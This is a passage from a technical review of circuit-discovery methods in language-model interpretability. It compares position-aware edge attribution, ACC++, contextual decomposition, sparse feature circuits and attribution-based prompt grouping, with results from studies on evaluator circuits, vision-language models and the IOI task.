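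Gemma-3-12B failed on RewardBench and Yelp, where 200 edges recovered about 0%. Llama-3.1-8B narrowly failed on MNLI, reaching about 82%, but on Yelp it peaked at about 40% and then declined.

This test is easier to pass than the one Haklay and colleagues used. In their test, each component computes its output from whatever the circuit passes to it, so a circuit with a gap near the input fails. In this one, a restored edge carries a value from the full clean run. If a late MLP block's output already encodes a rating of 5, restoring that output at the last token brings back the 5, even if the circuit contains no edge that reads the text. Gemma-3-27B recovered 102% on RewardBench with five edges, which Feldhus and colleagues attribute to a few edges in deep layers. Those five edges probably carry the finished rating and reveal little about how the model computed it.

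### The shared evaluator

For each dataset, Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit on prompts that ask for a label, such as yes or no. They call the part both circuits share the Latent Evaluator and the remaining parts the Task Formatters. In their account, the evaluator consists mainly of MLP blocks in the middle and late layers and computes one judgement. Separate branches then turn that judgement into a number or a label, and the inconsistency arises there.

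The most direct test took the evaluator's activations from a prompt that had earned a high rating and inserted them into a label prompt about a bad text. If the evaluator carries the judgement, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it changed for at least 99% of pairs on four tasks and for 66% on Yelp. In the other four models, it changed for more than half of the pairs in only 2 of 19 combinations of model and task.

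Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the formatters, but they acknowledge that the evaluator's activations may also depend on the format. In a second experiment, they computed a direction in activation space on one rating task and added it to the evaluator's components on another, which raised ratings in all five models. For Qwen2.5-7B, a direction from CoLA raised the average MNLI rating from 2.75 to 4.94. But directions from yes/no prompts mostly failed to raise ratings. So there is good evidence that different tasks share a judgement, but only Qwen2.5-7B provides strong evidence that different formats do too.

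The evaluator may also be used for more than judging. Circuits for two sets of factual questions included 49 to 92% of its components, compared with about 5% expected by chance. However, both sets ask for a verdict such as true or false, so answering them may involve some judging too. In Gemma-3-12B, switching off the evaluator cut accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from about 80% to 18%, a far larger drop than switching off random components caused. Two of the four failures were also in this model, and Feldhus and colleagues think judging and knowledge are entangled in it.

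### What the positions added

Feldhus and colleagues used positions to rank the edges but ignored position when they compared circuits, so an edge counts as shared between two tasks even if one task uses it in the text and the other in the question. By this measure, 61% of the components and 35% of the edges that appear in either the CoLA or the MNLI circuit in Gemma-3-12B appear in both.

The evaluator finding is therefore about components, and a search that pooled scores across positions might have found the same ones. The study has no pooled baseline, so it can't show that the search needed positions. One could test this with little compute by summing each edge's absolute token-level scores over all tokens, taking the top edges again and checking whether the same evaluator appears.

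Positions did matter for describing what individual heads do. In Gemma-3-12B's circuit for rating grammar, heads 18.3 and 19.0 carry information from the sentence to the question. Head 23.3 carries it towards the end of the question, and heads 44.8 and 46.12 carry it from there to "Rating".

The positions also show that a component can have different roles in different tasks. When the model rates grammar, head 20.9 passes information from the end of the sentence and the start of the question to later parts of the question. When it rates similarity, the same head picks out words in the second sentence that differ in meaning from the first. A comparison of components alone would count head 20.9 as shared by the two tasks.

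In the similarity task, the model seems to collect its comparison at the question mark before it prepares an answer. In layers 22 to 24, the circuit's MLP activity is concentrated at the question mark, and several heads carry information from there to the "Rating" token and the colon. From layer 25 on, the MLP activity moves to the end of the prompt.

These descriptions come from reading maps of the scores and should be confirmed by patching. Single edges are the least reliable. When Feldhus and colleagues split the pairs for a task into two halves and searched each half, the two sets of top 100 edges overlapped by 22 to 78%, even with positions ignored. On a set of 10 pairs, PEAP's edges overlapped with ACDC's by only 2 to 3%. A route that appears in several tasks, or in both heads and MLP blocks, is more reliable than any single edge on it.

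### Splitting a prompt into three regions

Prompts cannot be aligned token by token when one version of a task has a picture where the other has words. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) therefore divided prompts into three broad regions. They studied Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, which accept both images and text, on counting objects, arithmetic, ordering coloured objects, recalling facts and recognising the mood of a scene. Accuracy was higher on text in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Gemma-3-12B, for example, counted correctly in 89.3% of text prompts and 73.4% of image prompts.

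They scored attention heads and individual MLP neurons instead of edges, separately at each position, and averaged the gradient over five steps as in EAP-IG. They took the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging across prompts, which kept opposite effects from canceling and made a sign correction unnecessary. The drawback is that these scores show where each component acts but not where it sends its output.

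For each task, they kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. These circuits contained 1 to 20% of the components for text and 3 to 20% for images. They then divided each circuit by region:

| Region | Contents | How positions correspond | Overlap between text and image | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data | the text or the image | not at all, so positions are dropped | near zero | faithfulness falls to the random level |
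| query | the question | word by word | 12% | small |
| last token | where the answer begins | one to one | 38% | small |

The overlaps are averages, corrected for chance. Two random circuits that each contain 20% of the components share 11% of their combined components, while two that each contain 2% share only 1%. Nikankin and colleagues rescale the overlap so that 0 is the level expected from random circuits and 1 means the circuits are identical. A raw overlap of 20% becomes 0.10 for the larger circuits and 0.19 for the smaller ones.

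The near-zero value for the data region may mean that the overlap is no greater than chance, even if the circuits share many components. An image takes up many tokens, and a circuit that keeps different components at each token can include most of the model once positions are ignored. Random circuits of the same size would then also overlap heavily.

### Swapping one region at a time

Circuits with different components can still perform the same function, so Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts between the text and image circuits. To test the query region, they ran the text task with the text circuit's data and last-token parts and the image circuit's query part. They then did the reverse on the image task and averaged the two results. A swap only changes which components run normally and doesn't move any activations from an image prompt into a text prompt.

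Faithfulness stayed high after swapping the query part or the last-token part, although few of the components were the same. Swapping the data part lowered it to the level of a random part of the same size. This happened even though Nikankin and colleagues let each borrowed component run at every data token, because they could not match words with pieces of an image. The models therefore seem to process the two kinds of data differently.

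The researchers used this to choose where to intervene. They found that a model's activations for an image gradually become more similar to those for the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after the model has passed the information on to later tokens. So they ran each image prompt twice. In the second run, they replaced the image tokens' activations in earlier layers with activations saved from later layers of the first run. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to text.

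The true gain may be smaller, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for each model and task and reported the best one, apparently chosen on the same prompts used to measure the gain. Some gains are also small. The mood task had 245 images, so Qwen2-7B-VL's gain of 2.1 points amounts to about five images.

The control experiment applied the same procedure to text prompts, to test whether the extra computation alone would help. The gain was smaller with text in about 79% of cases. But Qwen2-7B-VL already scored 99.2% on arithmetic and 97.4% on mood in text, so those scores had little room to improve. The strongest evidence comes from VQAv2, a standard test of image understanding, where the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions.

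### When a region has more than one route

The same three regions help trace information through a model, but the route can change with the task. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave a model two images that called for different answers to the same question. They replaced the question tokens' activations for one image with those for the other and checked which image the answer followed.

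In Qwen3-VL-4B, information about an object's identity went directly from the image to the last token. For questions about the relative position of two objects, the information first passed through the question's tokens. When the activations at those tokens were replaced, the answer followed the replacements in 98% of cases with simple drawings. For questions about the location of a single object, it did so in 0% of cases with drawings and about 90% with photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object recognition towards the route through the question. A circuit averaged over drawings and photographs would mix two mechanisms, even if every prompt has the same three regions.

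Salazar and colleagues also found that ablation can hide the route a model normally uses. Their first experiment had shown that, in object recognition, the last token normally takes the answer from the image. But when they stopped it from attending to the image, accuracy did not fall, because the model used the route through the question instead. The swaps could mislead in a similar way, since testing a circuit involves ablating everything else. A borrowed query part that works may be a route the model could use but normally doesn't.

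### Choosing how much position to keep

Requiring prompts of equal length is simpler than using a schema, because nobody has to mark spans or check a language model's work, but it limits which prompts a study can include. Nikankin and colleagues cut scene descriptions to exactly 20 tokens, often in mid-sentence, and used only names of a fixed length for factual recall. They left out the shapes of objects because words such as "sphere" differ from others in token count. For the ordering task, every colour also had to be a single token, which left 472 text prompts for Pixtral-12B, compared with 1,865 for the other two models. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that matched pairs are much harder to construct for natural text and for behaviour that takes several steps.

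Words at the same position can play different roles even when prompts have the same length. In the counting task, the third word is the object to count in one prompt and a distraction in the next, so averaging at that position mixes the two roles. A study that can't match roles within a region loses little by treating the region as a whole when interpreting the circuit.

Regions can show whether two versions of a task differ in how the model reads the data or in how it produces the answer, but they are too coarse to show a mechanism that works within one region. For example, the IOI circuit's path from S1 to S2 would lie entirely within the data region.

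Both studies ranked at the level of tokens and grouped or dropped positions only afterwards, which kept opposite effects at different tokens from cancelling.

Feldhus and colleagues could have kept more position information when comparing circuits across tasks. Their rating prompts all consist of a text, a question and a place for the rating, and their circuit diagrams already colour the tokens by these three parts. If they had also labelled each edge with the parts it connects, they would not have counted an edge as shared when it acts on the text in one task and on the question in another.

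## Other ways to keep positions when no common schema fits

A schema works only if every prompt has the same roles in the same order. When prompts differ in this respect, researchers can trace each prompt separately, align only a few tokens, build the circuit from more specific parts than heads and MLP blocks, or sort the prompts into groups before averaging. Each option lacks something that PEAP with a schema provides.

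### Tracing one prompt at a time

A circuit for a single prompt needs no alignment with other prompts. PEAP can produce one because it scores each prompt separately, but it still needs replacement values from a counterfactual or an average. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present ACC++, which needs neither. Given a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ looks for the earlier outputs that caused that attention.

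The attention score between tokens $t$ and $t'$ depends on the residual stream vectors $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ and on a matrix $\Omega$, which combines the head's query and key weights. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Since $x_t$ is the sum of the earlier components' outputs $o_c$, the score is a sum over all combinations of a component and a direction:

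$$x_t^{\top}\Omega\,x_{t'}=\sum_c\sum_k \sigma_k\,(o_c\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_{t'})$$

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs of directions, and a head in the last layer reads 144 earlier outputs, which makes about 9,200 combinations. ACC++ ranks these by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them one by one, starting from the top, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed combinations become edges of the circuit. ACC++ then does the same for the keys. The search starts from the components that directly affect the answer and is repeated for every head it finds.

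For IOI, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended to all of them equally. At the last token of a 14-token prompt, the threshold is 0.18. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0, so "Mary" gets a weight of 0.81. One component contributes 2 to the score, a second contributes 1 and a third contributes 0.6. Removing the first lowers the weight to 0.36, and removing the second as well lowers it to 0.17. The search stops because the weight is now below the threshold, so the circuit has two edges and omits the third component.

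Removing outputs in sequence deals with redundancy between components that write the same thing. If there are two, the weight stays high after the first removal and the search continues to the second, whereas PEAP could rank both low.

On IOI, the resulting circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges in GPT-2 small, 76 and 147 in Pythia-160M, and 87 and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The method's predecessor needed 205 nodes and 639 edges in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP blocks, so a node must be a component at particular tokens. These sizes aren't comparable with those of PEAP circuits, because Franco and colleagues compared their circuits with published ones and ablated individual edges, while a PEAP circuit has to reproduce the model's answer with everything else ablated.

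ACC++ also leaves out a lot. It explains why a head attends to a token but not where the value it copies comes from, whereas the value-only shortcut leaves out why the head attends there. ACC++ doesn't trace the causes of an MLP block's output either, so a path ends when it reaches one. Both omissions matter for Greater-Than, where the heads depend mainly on values and pass the start year to MLP blocks.

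The positions of key edges also need careful interpretation. A key affects attention only relative to the keys at competing tokens, so ACC++ removes a component's contribution from all of them at once. A component could therefore count as a cause of attention to "Mary" because it lowers the score of "John", even if it writes nothing at "Mary".

### What separate circuits imply for averaging

Franco and colleagues traced 100 IOI prompts for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept those that the model answered correctly. They then measured how many edges each pair of circuits shared, counting two edges as the same only if they used the same direction, and grouped similar circuits.

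In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that followed the wording, with no consistent split by name order. Neither pattern was clear in Gemma-2 2B. The comparison ignored token positions, so the split in GPT-2 small does not come only from the names changing places.

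In GPT-2 small, Name Mover Head 9.9 uses different signals depending on the order of the names. In a typical BABA prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. In an ABBA prompt, the indirect object comes first, so the head relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. This account is based on one representative prompt for each order and on descriptions written by a language model. In a larger automated test, only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that reliably fitted their strongest examples better than it fitted random text.

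In Pythia-160M, a small change of wording can add a step to the model's computation. Head 4.5 responds to the repeated name in prompts where two people "were working at" or "were commuting to" a place. The second wording also repeats the word "to", and the head then acts on the last "to" as well. A single schema for both wordings would average this step over both kinds of prompt, though it occurs in only one.

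The results from GPT-2 small support Haklay and colleagues' decision to search the two name orders separately. But circuits with different edges can do the same job, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found, so it is also worth checking whether a circuit from one order works on the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports this for pooled EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the edges, where a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model:

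| Model | ABBA prompts: own circuit / BABA circuit | BABA prompts: own circuit / ABBA circuit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.85 / 1.01 | 0.99 / 0.85 |

The largest loss by far is in GPT-2 small, when the ABBA circuit runs on BABA prompts. The order hardly matters in Qwen. Two schemas therefore seem more necessary for GPT-2 small than for the larger models, although a position-specific search still has to handle links that exist in only one order. For Pythia-160M, splitting by order isn't enough. A researcher should test whether circuits transfer between wordings before averaging over all 15.

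Translations raise a similar problem. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language, although they mostly contained the same heads and MLP blocks across the four languages. The circuits differed in the directions that carried information between components. A PEAP edge doesn't record a direction, so finding the same edge in two languages would not show that it carries the same information in both.

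### Splitting activations into relevant and irrelevant parts

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that can score heads at particular tokens without gradients. To test a head, the program splits the head's output into an irrelevant part $\gamma$, which is its average over reference prompts, and a relevant part $\beta$, which is the rest. It carries both parts through the later layers and measures how large $\beta$ is compared with $\gamma$ at a target. The first target is the model's output, and later targets are the heads that the program has just selected.

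For a linear step, the program multiplies each part by the weights and divides the bias between the results in proportion to their sizes. The two parts still sum to the output, but $\beta$ is not the effect of an ablation. Suppose a head writes 3 and its average is 1, so $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$. If the next step computes $2x+3$, the output is 9. The two parts become 4 and 2, and the bias adds 2 and 1 to them, giving $\beta=6$ and $\gamma=3$. Replacing the head's output with its average would lower the result from 9 to 5, a change of 4 rather than 6.

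The rule for attention is harder to justify. The program calculates relevant attention scores from only the relevant parts of the query and key, and applies a separate softmax to them. If the head under test writes only at token 8 and a head in the next layer acts at token 12, the second head's query has no relevant part. All 12 relevant scores are therefore zero, and the softmax gives each token a weight of 1/12. The relevant part of the value at token 8 gets this weight whether the second head actually puts 90% of its attention there or none. This follows from the printed equations, but the released code may handle the case differently, so anyone using the method to study links between tokens should check.

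Despite this, the method found many of the right heads on IOI. Hsu and colleagues listed the heads with the highest relevance at the tokens of the hand-made circuit:

| Group in the hand-made circuit | Token | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover Heads | End | 3 of 3 |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | End | 2 of 2 |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | End | 3 of 8 |
| S-Inhibition Heads | End | 3 of 4 |
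| Induction Heads | S2 | 3 of 4 |
| Duplicate Token Heads | S2 | 1 of 3 |
| Previous Token Heads | S1+1 | 2 of 2 |

That is 17 of 26 heads, counting one Previous Token Head that they call "a top contender". The list of relevant heads also included some that the hand-made circuit lacks. However, the researchers used the original analysis to decide which token to examine at each step. The test therefore shows that the method can pick out heads at a known token, but not that it can find the token.

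Their main result is that a head from the hand-made circuit ranks above a head from outside it 97% of the time, averaged over three tasks. This measure doesn't involve positions. Their best circuit for the docstring task also ignored positions, and it lacked head 2.0, a link in the hand-made circuit's path between tokens.

Keeping positions makes the method require much more computation. Each source needs roughly one forward pass, so a round over GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes up to 144 passes per prompt, and a round over the same heads at each of 14 tokens takes up to 2,016. The published running times of a few seconds are for heads without positions. Like mean ablation, the method needs averages from tokens with the same role, so it still requires some alignment.

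### Positions in sparse feature circuits

When prompts have no roles in common, researchers can give up positions and divide the components more finely instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features as the nodes of their circuits, and handled positions by a simple rule:

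- In templated data, where matching positions have consistent roles, they averaged each node's and edge's score over examples separately at each position.
- In free text, they first summed the scores over all tokens of an example and then averaged over examples.

The rule for free text uses the same signed sum that causes cancellation in pooled EAP, but it probably does less damage here. Marks and colleagues had no counterfactuals for free text, so they replaced activations with zero. A feature that is inactive at a token is already zero there, so its score is also zero. In a 50-token text, a feature active at two tokens therefore adds only two scores to its sum, while an attention head produces output at all 50. The two scores can still have opposite signs, but fewer small errors can accumulate in the sum.

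Circuits without positions can be useful when it is enough to know what each feature represents. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the profession perfectly. The circuit they found in Pythia-70M contained 67 features. A person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, including features for language associated with women. Removing these 55 raised the classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

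In sentences that begin like "The girls that the teacher sees", some features first detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others then detect the end of the relative clause and help move this information to the position where the model predicts the verb. The researchers could keep the positions and see these steps because the sentences follow a template.

The main drawback is having to train the autoencoders, although some models already have public ones. The features also don't fully capture the model's activations, so the circuits include the remaining error as extra nodes. Removing those nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

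### Grouping prompts before averaging

Prompts that look alike may not share a mechanism. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted a large collection of text into groups and found a circuit for each. One group seemed to involve continuing numbered sequences. Its circuit combined general features for "the next item" with others that detect a specific pattern, such as a letter that was followed by "3" earlier in the text.

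A high faithfulness score doesn't reveal such a mixture. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. A circuit found on additions scored −0.17 on boxes, and a circuit found on boxes scored 0.12 on additions. A circuit found on an equal mix of both tasks scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. But 15% of its edges belonged only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit.

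Different forms of a single task can also need different circuits. Among 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI with two or three people, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One comparison tested position directly, using prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the last, while the circuit for the last object scored 0.93. The first circuit is pooled across token positions, so it should have worked on the last object too if the model used the same edges at different tokens. Its low score is good evidence that the model uses different edges.

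The proposed remedy is to group prompts by their attribution scores before averaging. For each prompt, the program finds the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score and records only which edges are in it. It compresses each record to 20 numbers, uses a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar numbers, and builds a circuit for each group.

When the data mixed different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. Within a task, the method did well on the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. All of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the box prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the groups also gave circuits that clearly worked on different variants, while random groups showed some separation of this kind in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups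 were not consistently better than random ones.

The method is therefore suited to finding large differences, not subtle ones. Within a task, it also relied on the researchers to supply the number of variants, after an automatic rule had split the data into too many groups. Someone with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know that number and would need to try several.

The published version sums each edge's scores over tokens before grouping, which removes the need for alignment but lets positive and negative scores cancel. To find position-specific circuits, a researcher could instead group the prompts by the sum of absolute scores, then write a schema and run PEAP for each group. Each group would have to be large enough to run PEAP on, and prompts that use the same edges at different tokens could still end up together. The researcher could check the result by testing each circuit on new prompts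 from the other groups and comparing with random groups of the same size.

### Choosing a method for the data

| Method | Counterfactuals | Alignment between prompts | Main cost | What the circuit describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAP with a schema | yes, or averages | every token belongs to a span | three passes per prompt pair, and recomputed head outputs | a task |
| ACC++ | no | none | one forward pass per prompt, and a search for every attention link | one prompt |
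| Contextual decomposition | averages from reference prompts | at the tokens examined | about one forward pass per head and token in each round | a task, or one prompt |
| Sparse feature circuits | no, if zero ablation is acceptable | none in free text | training the autoencoders | a task or a group of texts, without positions in free text |
| Grouping by attribution | yes, with equal length within a pair | none | scores for each prompt, and one circuit per group | a group of prompts, without positions |

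The other methods offer little advantage over PEAP when all prompts come from a single, fully aligned template. When prompts come from several templates with a few possible orders, it makes sense to write one schema per order. Pooled circuits take little compute, so they can be used first to check whether the orders and wordings need separate searches.

Lists and conversations of varying length are harder. Grouping examples by attribution can show whether the circuit depends on the number of items or on which item the question is about. If it does, each group needs its own schema. If the groups are too small for that, a researcher can align only the question and the last few tokens and pool the rest.

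For free text without counterfactuals, sparse feature circuits are a good choice if the model already has trained autoencoders. Otherwise, ACC++ can show why heads attend where they do in individual texts. If counterfactuals of equal length exist, a pooled search that ranks edges by the sum of their absolute scores is simpler, and the token-level scores can still show where an edge acts in a particular prompt.

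Someone who wants to explain one surprising answer should first try PEAP on that prompt alone if they can write a counterfactual of the same length, because PEAP also covers values and MLP blocks. If no sensible counterfactual exists, they can use ACC++ instead. Neither method's circuit should be treated as an explanation of the whole task until it has worked on other prompts.
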